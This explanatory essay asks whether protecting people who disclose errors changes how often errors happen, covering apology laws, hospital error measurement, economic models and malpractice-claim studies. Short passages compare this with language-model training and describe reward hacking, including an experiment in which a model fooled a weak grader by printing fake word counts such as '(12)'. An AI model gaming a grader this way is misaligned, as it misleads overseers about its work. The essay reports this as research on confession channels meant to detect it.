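# Does making error disclosure safe change how often errors happen?

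## Errors, disclosure and the difficulty of counting either

Error disclosure is the practice of telling people that something has gone wrong with work they depend on. Fear often prevents it. A surgeon who admits a slip may face a lawsuit, and a nurse who reports a wrong dose may face an angry manager. Since the late 1990s, hospitals and legislatures, above all in the United States, have tried to make disclosure safer by shielding apologies from use in court and replacing habitual denial with procedures for admitting errors. Supporters hope for fewer lawsuits, and also for fewer mistakes, because managers can only fix problems they hear about. But if people are careful partly because they fear the consequences of mistakes, reducing those consequences could make them less careful. Whether protection makes errors more or less common is therefore an empirical question.

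AI developers now face a version of this problem. They train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model can learn to score well without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Developers want the model to report when this happens, but if reporting lowers its score, training will teach it not to. Some have therefore tried letting the model admit misbehavior without penalty. Hospitals and AI developers both depend on reports from whoever is best placed to see a failure, and penalties that discourage failures also discourage reporting them.

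### Errors, harm and two kinds of telling

An error is a failure to do what was intended or required, whether or not it causes harm. An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. If a pharmacist catches a fourfold overdose before it reaches the ward, that is an error but not an adverse event. Adverse events can also happen without an error, as when a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a correctly chosen drug. The allergy example comes from *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), a study by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its physician reviewers judged 43% of the harm they found to be preventable and 56% not, so a hospital that made no errors would still see a good deal of harm.

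Disclosure means telling the person affected by an error, or the person relying on the work, about it. An incident report goes to an employer, a regulator or a safety body. A nurse can file an incident report about a wrong dose without the patient learning of it, and a doctor can apologize to a patient for an error without filing a report. An incident report may lead to discipline, while disclosure may lead to a claim, which is a demand for compensation that may or may not become a lawsuit.

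An apology law prevents an apology from being used as evidence in court. A partial law covers only expressions of sympathy, and a full law also covers admissions of fault.

A communication-and-resolution program (CRP) is a hospital procedure for telling patients about harm, investigating it, apologizing and offering compensation where care fell short. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) traces these programs to "disclosure and apology" efforts of the late 1990s, to which the University of Michigan and other pioneers added unprompted offers of money.

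A confession channel is a separate output in which an AI model reports its own failures. The model is rewarded for the confession only if it is honest, and it keeps the reward for its main answer whatever it confesses. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a scheme in which a model that truthfully admits to hacking a test earns additional reward for admitting it.

These arrangements offer very different degrees of protection. An apology law leaves the patient free to sue on other evidence, and a CRP may end with the hospital paying. The confession channel offers the most protection, since nothing the model admits counts against it in training.

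### Four links between protection and the error rate

Protection can affect errors only through a chain of intermediate steps, and each of them can fail.

People may not disclose more errors just because the law protects them when they do. Besides fear of litigation, Benjamin and Gallagher list fear for one's reputation and dread of meeting an upset family, and a rule of evidence removes neither.

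An honest account of an error may calm a patient who would otherwise have sued out of anger or suspicion, but it may also alert a patient who did not know they had grounds for a claim.

The learning effect is the fall in later errors that comes from finding and fixing the causes of disclosed ones. Someone has to investigate the error and make a change, and the change has to work. This process often stops early. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 follow-up to the study of harm, found that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer.

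Protecting people who disclose errors may weaken deterrence, which is the extra care people take because they expect to be punished for errors. This can happen even if nobody discloses more than before.

The error rate reflects both how much an institution learns from disclosed errors and how much deterrence it loses by making disclosure safe. A rise in disclosure doesn't show how large either effect is, and lawsuits may fall only because patients are less angry.

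### What a count of reports measures

The obvious way to find out whether errors have become rarer is to count the reports of them. It fails because the number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = errors × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported once noticed

Hospital data show how small the last two can be. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, audited the medication charts of 7,785 patient records at two Australian children's hospitals and compared the errors they found with the hospitals' incident reports. They found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors. Staff had noticed 580 of them, or 26.1%, and 25 had an incident report, about 4% of the number noticed. In the terms of the identity, 2,224 × 0.261 × 0.043 is roughly 25. The incident system therefore held about one in ninety of these errors. Staff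 had not noticed most of the unreported ones, so a promise of protection could not have brought those to light.

Noticing errors matters for AI models too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, an account of their work on confession training, OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models more often failed to confess when the original failure came from confusion than when it was intentional.

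Suppose a reform makes staff more willing to report errors and, for simplicity, that they notice every error. Before the reform, a hospital has 100 errors a year and staff report 20% of them, which gives 20 reports. Afterward they report 60%. If the number of errors stays the same, there are 60 reports. If the reform also makes care safer and errors fall to 80, there are 48. If it makes staff careless and errors rise to 120, there are 72. Reports more than double in every case, so an observer who sees only the reports can't tell whether care became safer. Because the share of errors reported has tripled, errors would have to fall by two thirds, to about 33, to keep the number of reports at 20. Very few safety reforms could reduce errors that much, so reports will usually rise even when such a reform makes care safer, and it will appear to have failed.

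For its first national study, published in 2010, the HHS Office of Inspector General had reviewers examine the records of a sample of 780 hospital patients from October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. The reviewers found 302 harm events, and a 2012 follow-up found that the hospitals' own systems had captured only 14% of such events. *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (Danford, 2025) gives the results for October 2018, when reviewers found 299 harm events in a sample of 770 patients and the hospitals had captured about half. Applied to the full samples, those shares give about 42 recorded events in October 2008 and 150 in October 2018. These figures are rough, and the inspector general notes limits to comparing the two studies. Still, anyone relying on the hospitals' records would have seen harm more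 than triple over a decade in which independent reviewers found it almost unchanged.

Comparisons between hospitals go wrong in the same way. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate in the audit, so a regulator ranking the two by their reports would have put them in the wrong order.

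### Edmondson's eight nursing units

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. Edmondson had set out expecting to find that hospital units with better leadership and working relationships made fewer drug errors. She studied eight units, randomly selected from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 per 1,000 patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another. Edmondson meanwhile surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

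The units with better ratings had more detected errors. The detected error rate correlated at 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching, 0.74 with the quality of relationships in the unit and 0.76 with how well members thought the unit performed, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Edmondson attributed this to staff in well-led units being more willing to let others see errors.

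Several details support her. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while those that chart review also found correlated at only 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If good managers had more mistakes on their units, the second correlation should have been stronger. Drug reactions that involved no error were unrelated to leadership, which counts against the idea that the well-led units simply had sicker patients on more drugs. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey answers nor the error rates, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

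The sample is only eight units, however, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with detected errors at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. The study also gives no estimate of how many errors each unit actually made. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate detected errors from actual ones in her data, and she only speculated that open units make fewer errors. *Secret Errors Kill*, a Harvard Magazine article based on an interview with her, makes the stronger claim that leaders who bring errors into the open can cut mistakes significantly in the long run. That may be true, but the data from these eight units do not show it.

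*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine quantitative studies linking objective safety outcomes to psychological safety, now the standard term for a shared belief that speaking up is safe. Five found a significant relationship, but the outcomes ranged from reported errors to the use of restraints on psychiatric wards. One study of 318 hospital employees found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher, the opposite of what Edmondson found. Another used infection rates, which depend much less on people's willingness to report errors, and found no significant association with bloodstream infections from central lines or urinary infections from catheters. The reviewers drew no clear conclusion and noted that frequent reporting can be a sign of either high or low psychological safety.

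### Measures that do not depend on a confession

To learn whether protecting people who disclose errors changes the error rate, researchers need a count that does not depend on willingness to report. Each of the available counts misses some errors, and they don't all miss the same ones.

Chart review is the most common method, and it doesn't require staff to admit errors. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's version, nurses screen patient records for "triggers", clues such as a documented fall. Physicians then read the flagged records in full to decide whether care caused harm and whether better care would have prevented it. But reviewers see only what someone wrote down. A reform that makes staff more candid may also make their notes more candid, which could raise the count even if errors haven't increased. The method also looks for harm, so it misses most errors that a colleague caught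 in time. Results vary with the patients and the version of the tool, and harm rates in the studies that the inspector general collected ranged from 9% to 33%.

Watching the work directly catches more errors. Li and colleagues had observers watch staff give 5,137 doses to children and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, 144 of which had caused actual harm. None had an incident report. Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared methods on the same 2,556 doses and found observation more accurate than either chart review or incident reports, but it cost more than seven times as much per dose as chart review. That expense makes observation hard to run across whole states for years, as a study of a law would require. People may also work more carefully when observed. The count also depends on what the observer treats as an error. The 2024 study *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?* found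 at least one error in 98.8% of doses in three transplant wards. It notes that some studies count a dose given at the wrong time or with poor sterile technique as an error, which makes rates hard to compare.

Hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone feels safe disclosing errors. But most errors kill nobody and most hospital deaths come from disease, so even a large change in the error rate may barely affect mortality. Counting only unexpected deaths helps only somewhat. Lodato, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors for unexpected death in patients*, studied 236 deaths that clinicians at one American hospital system had classed as unexpected. The system's CRP reviews found a possible safety improvement in 83 of them.

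Independent checking looks easier with an AI model, because a developer can rerun a task thousands of times and grade every answer, but the grader can be fooled. In an experiment that Barak and colleagues describe, a model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weaker model that counted words badly judged the answers. The model being trained learned to print the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", regardless of the sentence's true length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures, while the accuracy of the trained model's confessions rose to nearly 100%. A developer who trusted the judge would have counted too few errors, and the undercount would have grown as the hacking spread. A short word-counting program would have caught the problem, but few of the tasks people give to AI models can be checked so exactly.

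## Why protection could raise or lower the number of errors

How careful people are depends partly on how severe the consequences of an error are likely to be for them. Protections for disclosure change that severity by very different amounts, and economists have worked out what effect each change should have.

### Three kinds of protection

Some protections cover only the disclosure itself. Under an apology law, for example, a patient can still prove the error from the medical records. Similarly, with an AI confession channel, a grader that detects reward hacking without relying on the confession can still give the model's main answer a lower score.

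Other protections reduce the penalty for people who come forward. For example, the US federal sentencing guidelines treat organizations more harshly if they fail to report their offenses (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*). Immunity, the most generous protection, removes the penalty for anyone who reports.

An example with invented numbers shows why the differences matter. Suppose a doctor can double-check each treatment plan, which cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 5% but takes time and effort, a burden of 2 points. The penalty for an error that comes to light is 100 points, and half of all errors do, so the expected penalty for an error is 50. Double-checking prevents 5 errors in every 100 cases, which spares the doctor an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points per case. That is more than the burden of checking, so a doctor who considers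 only these two factors will double-check and make 5 errors per 100 cases.

Under immunity, the doctor can report every error and pay nothing. Double-checking no longer saves the doctor anything, so the doctor stops, and errors double from 5 to 10 per 100 cases. The doctor reports all 10, and the hospital can look for their causes. But the hospital has to prevent more than half of them to bring errors below the original rate.

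A weaker protection may do no damage. Suppose an apology law removes a useful piece of evidence from a few cases, which lowers the expected penalty from 50 to 45. Double-checking still saves 2.25, so the doctor keeps doing it. The doctor stops only when the expected penalty drops below 40.

A whole profession would not have such a sharp threshold, because the cost of double-checking varies among doctors. If that cost were spread evenly from 0 to 5, half of doctors would double-check at an expected penalty of 50, and 45% would at a penalty of 45. Lowering the penalty from 50 to 45 would therefore raise errors from 7.5 to 7.75 per 100 cases, a change that a study could easily miss.

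In some settings, penalties already do little to deter carelessness. If only a quarter of errors came to light, the expected penalty for an error would be 25. Double-checking would reduce the doctor's expected penalty by only 1.25, so the doctor would already be skipping it. Immunity would then increase reporting without making anyone less careful. Real hospitals may be close to this case. In the Australian children's hospitals that Li and colleagues audited, staff noticed about a quarter of the potentially serious prescribing errors. Most doctors also want to avoid hurting patients, which gives them a reason to double-check whatever the penalty.

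### Charging a fee for reported errors

Kaplow and Shavell showed that an authority can persuade people to report their own violations without weakening deterrence. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and some gain more from it than others. The authority examines each person with probability *p* and charges a penalty *s* to anyone it finds responsible, so a violator who stays silent pays *ps* on average. A violator who reports the act pays a fee *r* instead and avoids examination.

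People who have committed the act will report it if *r* is no more than *ps*. They will commit it only if they gain at least as much as they expect to pay. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, people expect to pay the same as before, so the same people commit the act. But they all report it, and the authority saves the expense of examining them. The result also holds for accidents, as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical leak and reports any leak that happens anyway.

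In the doctor example, the fee is 0.5 × 100 = 50. An error costs the doctor 50 on average with or without a report, so double-checking still saves 2.5 and the doctor still does it. There are still 5 errors per 100 cases, but the hospital hears about all of them instead of half. Anything it learns from the extra reports is a net gain. A fee of 49 would make reporting cheaper for the doctor than not reporting, and double-checking would still save 2.45.

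This result weakens the case for immunity. Every error is reported under the fee, just as under immunity, but there are half as many errors. Kaplow and Shavell also prove that in their model the best fee is always above zero. If the authority starts with no fee and no examinations and raises both slightly, it deters the people who gain least from the harmful act. It spends almost nothing on examinations, because nearly everyone else commits the act and reports it. Their model has no learning effect, but adding one would favor immunity only if immunity brought in reports that a fee would not, since the hospital can learn just as much from an error that someone paid a fee to report.

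The fee also works only if people who hide errors risk a penalty. If the hospital stops looking for unreported errors, nobody will pay to report. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several kinds of harmful act, they find that the authority should examine people who claim to have done nothing wrong more often than people who confess.

In practice, people may stay silent because the discount for reporting is too small or because they underestimate the penalty they face. Some may not know they have done anything wrong. Others may know that detection is unlikely in their own case, which can undo the result altogether.

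Suppose half of the doctor's errors happen in plain view, where 90% are discovered, and half happen in private, where 10% are. The average chance of discovery is still half, so before making an error the doctor faces the same expected penalty of 50. If the hospital introduces a fee of 50 for reported errors, the doctor reports those made in plain view, paying 50 instead of an expected 90, but not those made in private, where the expected penalty is only 10. The average cost of an error falls to 30, so double-checking saves only 1.5 and the doctor stops doing it.

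A fee of 90 would restore deterrence, but the doctor would still hide the private errors. With a fee of 10, the doctor would disclose every error, but double-checking would save only 0.5. No single fee gets the private errors disclosed and also keeps the doctor careful. This is a serious limitation because private errors are the ones a hospital is least likely to find in any other way.

Leniency can strengthen deterrence when one party reports and another misbehaves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* describes research on companies that report offenses such as securities fraud and foreign bribery. As the punishment becomes milder, the probability of a crime first falls and then rises. A plausible explanation is that executives run a greater risk when their company has a reason to turn them in, but a company facing almost no punishment has little reason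 to prevent crime. Hospitals and their doctors are in a similar position, so protecting a hospital that reports errors may affect care differently from protecting the doctor who made them.

### Repairing harm early

An early report can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, studied environmental violations that firms can clean up afterward. Firms that report a violation always clean up when it is worth doing, while firms that stay silent clean up only if the authority catches them. The medical equivalent is giving an antidote to a patient who has received an overdose.

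Suppose an error does 100 units of harm if nobody acts on it and 20 if someone does. At the start of the doctor example, half of the 5 errors per 100 cases came to light, so the harm was 2.5 × 20 + 2.5 × 100 = 300. With a fee of 50, all 5 errors come to light and the harm is 100. With immunity, there are 10 errors, all of which come to light, and the harm is 200. Immunity therefore doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by a third, even if the hospital learns nothing. Whether the policy looks like a success depends on whether a study measures harm or counts errors.

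Innes also found that self-reporting lets the government spend less on enforcement, because it can threaten firms that don't report with stiffer penalties at no extra cost. In the doctor example, if a hospital doubled the penalty for concealed errors to 200, it would need to catch only a quarter of them to keep the expected penalty at 50.

### How an apology affects the decision to sue

Apology laws don't set a fee for errors, so what a doctor pays after one depends on whether the patient sues, which may depend on how the patient feels about the doctor. Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, point out that if patients cared only about money, doctors would never apologize, because patients wouldn't value the apology and would use it as evidence.

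Their model therefore includes a psychic cost of suing, meaning the discomfort of taking legal action against one's own doctor. Events happen in this order:

1. The doctor chooses how much effort to put into the patient's care.
2. The doctor sees how the patient has fared and decides whether to apologize.
3. The patient decides whether to sue.
4. If the patient sues, the doctor makes a single settlement offer.
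5. The patient accepts the offer or goes to trial.

An apology makes both suing and going to trial more uncomfortable for the patient. Without an apology law, an apology also raises the expected court award, because the patient can use it as evidence. The doctor apologizes only if doing so lowers the total they expect to pay.

Even in this simple setting, an apology can make a lawsuit more likely. Patients hesitate to sue partly because a trial is expensive and unpleasant. An apology makes an early settlement more likely, so suing becomes less daunting.

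Ho and Liu then add an apology law to the model and assume that patients value the apology as much as before. They prove that doctors apologize more often, fewer patients sue, and more of those who sue accept a settlement. Settlements and court costs are also lower.

The proof assumes that doctors and patients have the same information and that the law leaves doctors' effort unchanged, so it can't show whether the law affects how often errors happen. Ho and Liu warn that if patients can't observe effort, softening the consequences of poor performance could lower the quality of care. Economists call this moral hazard, which means being less careful because someone else bears the consequences of errors.

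In *Tort Reform through the Back Door*, Arbel and Kaplan (2016) argue against apology laws mainly on the ground that they can reduce the penalty for causing harm. Liability formally stays in place, but the penalty falls if apologies persuade victims to accept less money. In their example, a factory owner can save $4,000 by using a polluting process that does $5,000 of damage to a neighbor. If the owner had to pay for all the damage, the process would not be worth using. But if apologizing costs the owner $400 and persuades the neighbor to settle for $2,500, the owner pays $2,900 and comes out $1,100 ahead by using the process.

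Arbel and Kaplan accept that apologies are useful when they mainly save legal fees. They see a danger when apologies are easy to make and persuade victims to give up much of what they are owed, so they think apologizing should have some downside for the person who does it. In the doctor example, if patients who received an apology settled for half as much, the expected penalty would fall to 25 and the doctor would stop double-checking.

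The argument depends on people planning ahead. This is plausible for a company that trains its staff to apologize, the kind of case Arbel and Kaplan mostly have in mind, but less plausible for a doctor during a busy shift, who may not be thinking about a rule of evidence.

### How apologies could lead to more lawsuits

Many patients never learn that an error harmed them, because they can't easily tell a mistake from the natural course of an illness. McMichael (2018), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, argues that an apology can alert such a patient to malpractice. The patient can't use the apology in court but can look for evidence that a court will accept. Apology laws may therefore lead to more claims when doctors know more than their patients about what went wrong.

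Suppose the doctor in the example apologizes for every error, and 70% of patients then bring a claim but settle for 80. The expected penalty is now 56, compared with 50 for staying silent. Double-checking now saves 2.8, so the doctor has more reason to be careful. But a doctor who foresaw this and cared only about money would not apologize. The law backfires in this way only if something else leads doctors to apologize, such as conscience or a misjudgment of how patients will react.

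Apologies may also lose their value if they become too easy to make. *Why do apology laws fail* (Varela, 2021) presents a model in which some doctors sincerely want to restore the relationship with the patient, while others only want to avoid a trial. Without an apology law, apologizing is risky because a patient who rejects the apology can use it in court. Sincere doctors who value the relationship highly take the risk. Insincere doctors stay silent, since a judge can't easily distinguish them from doctors who did nothing wrong if they don't apologize. Patients can therefore trust the apologies they receive.

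An apology law removes the legal risk of apologizing, so insincere doctors begin to apologize too. Patients can't tell which apologies are sincere, and some who would once have settled go to court. The judge can no longer see which doctors made a sincere apology that the patient rejected, so he or she treats them like everyone else who denies fault. The average award against the whole group then rises.

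Varela finds that this happens mainly when the relationship is valuable to both sides, as with a family doctor. In a brief relationship, the legal risk may have kept even sincere doctors silent, and an apology law can then lead to more settlements, as legislators intended. In a related model in *Why Have Apology Laws Failed?*, however, Seidmann and Frones (2025) find that the law makes apologizing carry so little legal risk that no defendant can use an apology to show good faith, and no plaintiff drops a claim before trial.

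These accounts are about lawsuits, not care. But if an apology law makes lawsuits more frequent or more expensive, doctors have at least as much reason to avoid errors as before. The risk of carelessness is greatest when the law works as its supporters hope and doctors pay much less.

### What each account predicts

The predictions below cover disclosure, lawsuits and care, but not the learning effect, which could reduce errors wherever disclosure increases. For the accounts in which apologies lead to more lawsuits, the prediction about care is inferred from the higher expected penalty.

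| Account | Disclosure | Lawsuits or penalties | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee equal to the expected penalty (Kaplow and Shavell) | More | A certain fee replaces an uncertain penalty | Unchanged |
| Immunity for anyone who reports | More | None for reported errors | Less, if penalties had been encouraging care |
| Apology law, patients fully informed (Ho and Liu) | More | Fewer lawsuits, smaller and faster settlements | Unchanged by assumption; less if doctors respond to lower payments |
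| Apology law, apologies alert patients (McMichael) | More | More claims | Unchanged or more |
| Apology law, apologies lose credibility (Varela; Seidmann and Frones) | More insincere apologies | Fewer settlements, more trials | Unchanged or more |
| Apology law, doctors apologize no more than before (McMichael) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The predictions about lawsuits are hard to test because cases take time to resolve. The national data that Ho and Liu used include only cases that have ended in a payment. Suppose that errors in a given year lead to 50 such cases, and that 40% of them finish within three years. A researcher who looks after three years will find 20. Now suppose an apology law works as intended, so that there are only 45 cases but 60% finish within three years. The researcher will find 27 and may conclude that the law encouraged people to sue. The fall from 50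 to 45 will be visible only after many years, when nearly all the cases have finished. Ho and Liu give this explanation for the short-term rise in their own data.

Another test compares surgeons with other doctors. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), reason that a patient can usually trace an injury to an operation, whereas mistakes by doctors who don't operate may be hidden among years of appointments. If apologies alert patients to errors, apology laws should lead to more lawsuits against nonsurgeons than against surgeons. But Varela's model predicts the same pattern because nonsurgeons tend to have longer relationships with their patients. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether patients already knew about the error when the doctor apologized.

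## Apology laws: what they protect and what they did to disclosure and lawsuits

Before apology laws, a patient suing an American doctor could use the doctor's apology as evidence, since a plaintiff can generally tell the court what a defendant has admitted. McMichael cites a 1992 Vermont case, *Phinney v. Vinson*, in which a court treated a physician's apology as an admission. Even sympathy carried some risk. The committee behind Tennessee's rule noted that a remark like "I am sorry that you have suffered so much" might count as an admission, and that defense lawyers might advise clients against saying such things.

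Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986, and no other state did so until Texas in 1999. Ho and Liu list 36 laws by January 2009, including the District of Columbia's, and 12 of them date from 2005. The National Conference of State Legislatures now counts apology laws in 39 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, according to KevinMD (2026), a physician commentary site. Senators Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama proposed a federal version in 2005, but Congress did not pass it.

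Legislators mainly wanted less litigation. The legislator who introduced California's bill hoped "to reduce lawsuits and encourage settlements". Most of the laws apply only to health care, and Ho and Liu found just six states whose laws cover apologies in every industry.

### Sympathy and fault

Connecticut's law, for example, covers words and actions that express an apology, sympathy, goodwill or "fault". The speaker must be a health care provider or a provider's employee, and the listener must be the patient, a relative or a representative. The statement must concern suffering, injury or death that resulted from an "unanticipated outcome of medical care". If the patient sues or goes to arbitration, nobody can use the statement as an admission of liability. The wording covers only those proceedings, so it doesn't protect the speaker against an employer or a licensing board.

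This is a full law because it includes the word "fault." Colorado passed the first full law in 2003, and Arizona, Connecticut, Georgia and South Carolina followed. McMichael counts 35 partial laws, including the District of Columbia's. Virginia's law keeps apologies and expressions of sympathy out of court but specifically allows statements of fault as evidence.

Suppose a surgeon tells a family, "I'm so sorry this happened. I cut an artery by mistake." A law like Virginia's protects the first sentence but not the second, which is the one that discloses the error. The law works this way in most states, so it would give doctors there little new reason to reveal an error, even if they understood it perfectly.

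### What counts as an apology in Ohio

Courts have also disagreed about how to distinguish expressions of sympathy from admissions of fault. Ohio's 2004 law protected statements of sympathy and "apology" but, unlike Connecticut's, did not mention fault, so it was unclear whether the law covered a doctor's apology for a mistake.

In *Davis v. Wooster Orthopaedics & Sports Medicine* (2011), a family sued over a patient's death after back surgery. The surgeon had told them that he took full responsibility for what went wrong. An Ohio appeals court ruled that the state's apology law protected only expressions of sympathy, so the jury could hear what he had said. In *Stewart v. Vivian* (2017), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that a protected apology may include an acknowledgment that care fell below the proper standard. That case concerned a psychiatrist's remarks to the family of a patient who had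 hanged herself in a hospital.

Ohio doctors therefore waited 13 years to learn that their law covered admissions of fault. In 2012, a cautious lawyer would have cited *Davis* and advised them to say nothing.

The same ambiguity affects research. Ho and Liu classify Ohio's law as partial and note that one published count found eight full laws while another found five. They tested whether full and partial laws had different effects on claims, found no significant difference and combined the two groups. The test had little chance of detecting a difference because there were so few full laws and some disagreement about which they were.

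### Whether doctors apologized more

No published study appears to have counted apologies or disclosures in a state before and after it passed an apology law. The two main studies of litigation assume that the laws led to more apologies. Ho and Liu state this assumption and add that they know of no comprehensive set of malpractice cases that records whether the doctor apologized. The other study, by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, used an insurer's records, which also lacked this information, according to Relias Media's *Study: Apology Laws Don't Reduce Malpractice Claims*.

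In 2003, when only a few states had apology laws, Lamb and colleagues published a national survey of hospital risk managers, the staff who deal with a hospital's legal exposure. According to Ho and Liu, 92% of the managers said they responded to mistakes with an explanation and 87% would start an investigation, but only 68% would include an apology and 33% would accept responsibility. A similar survey a decade later could have shown whether the laws changed anything.

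Still, the 2003 figures suggest that partial laws addressed the smaller problem. Two thirds of the managers were already willing to apologize, but two thirds would not accept responsibility, and a partial law does not protect a hospital that accepts it.

*Sorry is Never Enough*, a 2016 draft by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, reports that about two thirds of the physicians and patients surveyed in 1989 agreed that better communication could reduce malpractice litigation. This suggests that many doctors already saw openness as legally useful. However, communication can mean much less than admitting a mistake, and the survey doesn't show what those doctors told their patients.

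More recent work shows how clinicians behave when there is no legal risk. In *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, Shannon, Espin and colleagues (2025) filmed 49 pairs of doctors and nurses in the United States and Canada. Each pair told an actress playing a patient about an error, either an insulin overdose or a lost tissue sample. All but two pairs apologized at least once, and the average was about three apologies per conversation. In 37 of the 38 American conversations, someone discussed who or what was responsible for the error. The actresses had instructions not to hint at a lawsuit, and nobody could sue over an invented injury. The participants knew how to apologize, but these simulations can't show whether a change in the rules of evidence would make them do so with a real patient.

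### Ho and Liu's estimates of the effect on lawsuits

Ho and Liu used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments made on behalf of individual doctors, dentists and other practitioners. Their sample contains 225,319 payments for incidents from 1991 onward. The average case took almost four years to resolve.

Their method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each state and year:

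log(paid claims) = β × (1 if an apology law was in force, otherwise 0) + state effect + year effect + controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California having more claims than Wyoming. The year effect accounts for national trends, and the controls include other malpractice reforms. After these adjustments, β is roughly the percentage change in paid claims associated with the law. It measures the law's effect only if states with and without laws would otherwise have followed the same trend. Ho and Liu found no sign of an effect in the five years before states passed their laws, which supports this assumption.

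Ho and Liu estimated that the laws increased paid claims by 14 to 15% and total payments by 20 to 28%. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for paid claims is about 9 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. As the previous section explained, a law that speeds up settlements can also temporarily increase the number of claims recorded in a database of finished cases. Ho and Liu checked whether this had happened.

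Ho and Liu compared the four states that passed apology laws before 2002 with states that had never passed one. When they included incidents up to 2007, the laws appeared to raise paid claims by about 23%. When they included only incidents up to 2000, so that nearly all the cases had had time to finish, the effect was almost exactly zero. They conclude that the laws do not increase claims in the long run and may reduce them.

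But the zero is based on very little data. Massachusetts already had its law when the data begin, so there is no earlier period to compare, and Florida did not pass its law until 2001. That leaves Texas in 1999 and 2000 and California in 2000. Three observations from the first months of these laws can't show much about the long run.

Second, Ho and Liu separated cases by severity. Paid claims for minor injuries, which tend to settle quickly, fell by 17 to 19%, while those for death and major permanent injury rose by 22 to 27%. Faster settlement would produce this pattern, although the fall in minor claims is only weakly statistically significant.

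Third, they directly measured how quickly cases were resolved. Among cases that had finished by 2009, the most severe were 19 to 20% more likely to be resolved in any given year if a law was in force. The average payment in these cases, typically about $343,000, was lower by $55,000 to $73,000, depending on the controls. (The paper's introduction puts the lower figure at $58,000.) Payments for moderately severe injuries fell by $17,000 to $27,000, though this estimate is less certain, and the dollar amount for minor injuries did not change significantly.

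Ho and Liu read the lower payments as evidence that apologies reduce anger, but if the laws brought in additional, weaker claims, the average would fall even with no change in patients' anger. The number of severe cases with a payment rose by about a quarter and the average payment fell by 16 to 21%, so the total paid for severe injuries stayed roughly the same. Cases also finished sooner, which somewhat favors Ho and Liu's reading, but weak claims may settle quickly too.

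In a companion paper, *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu estimate that the laws reduced the average payment across all types of case by $32,342, or 12.8%. The reductions were concentrated in obstetrics and anesthesia, in cases involving infants, and in cases of missed diagnosis or poor management. Ho and Liu expected apologies to matter most where the doctor-patient relationship matters most, which fits obstetrics better than anesthesia.

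The 12.8% average reduction in payments includes cases where the patient received no apology, so each additional apology would have to reduce the payment by much more than that to explain the whole effect. If every new apology cut the payment in half, doctors would have to be making new apologies in about a quarter of all paid cases. Part of the reduction could instead come from doctors who would have apologized anyway and whose words no longer counted against them, but nobody can tell how much without a count of apologies.

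The database also omits every claim that ended without a payment, which is more than half of them. It therefore misses any case where an apology persuaded a patient to drop a claim that would have failed anyway, or prompted a lawsuit that the patient went on to lose. Payments made in a hospital's name are missing too. Ho and Liu cite research suggesting that this leaves out about a fifth of cases.

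### One insurer's claims

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi avoided the problem of missing claims by getting records directly from a national malpractice insurer. It covered about 90% of the physicians in a single specialty, which the researchers agreed not to identify. The records run from 2004 to 2011 and include claims that ended without a payment. During those years, 24 states adopted apology laws and Illinois repealed its own, which gave the researchers many changes to study. Vanderbilt University (2017), describing an earlier version of the study, reports 3,517 claims and says three quarters of the physicians were surgeons.

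The study found that the laws had no substantial effect on surgeons' chance of facing a claim or on the average payment. For nonsurgeons, the laws raised the chance of being sued to almost one and a half times the national average. The number of claims against nonsurgeons did not change, but Newswise reports that those claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits and that payments more than doubled.

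The researchers take this gap as a sign that apologies alert patients to hidden errors, and some of the evidence fits. If apologies do this, full laws should increase lawsuits more than partial laws, because patients learn more from an admission of fault than from an expression of sympathy. In the 2016 draft, McMichael and colleagues estimated that partial laws raised nonsurgeons' chance of being sued by 50% relative to the national average and full laws by 75%.

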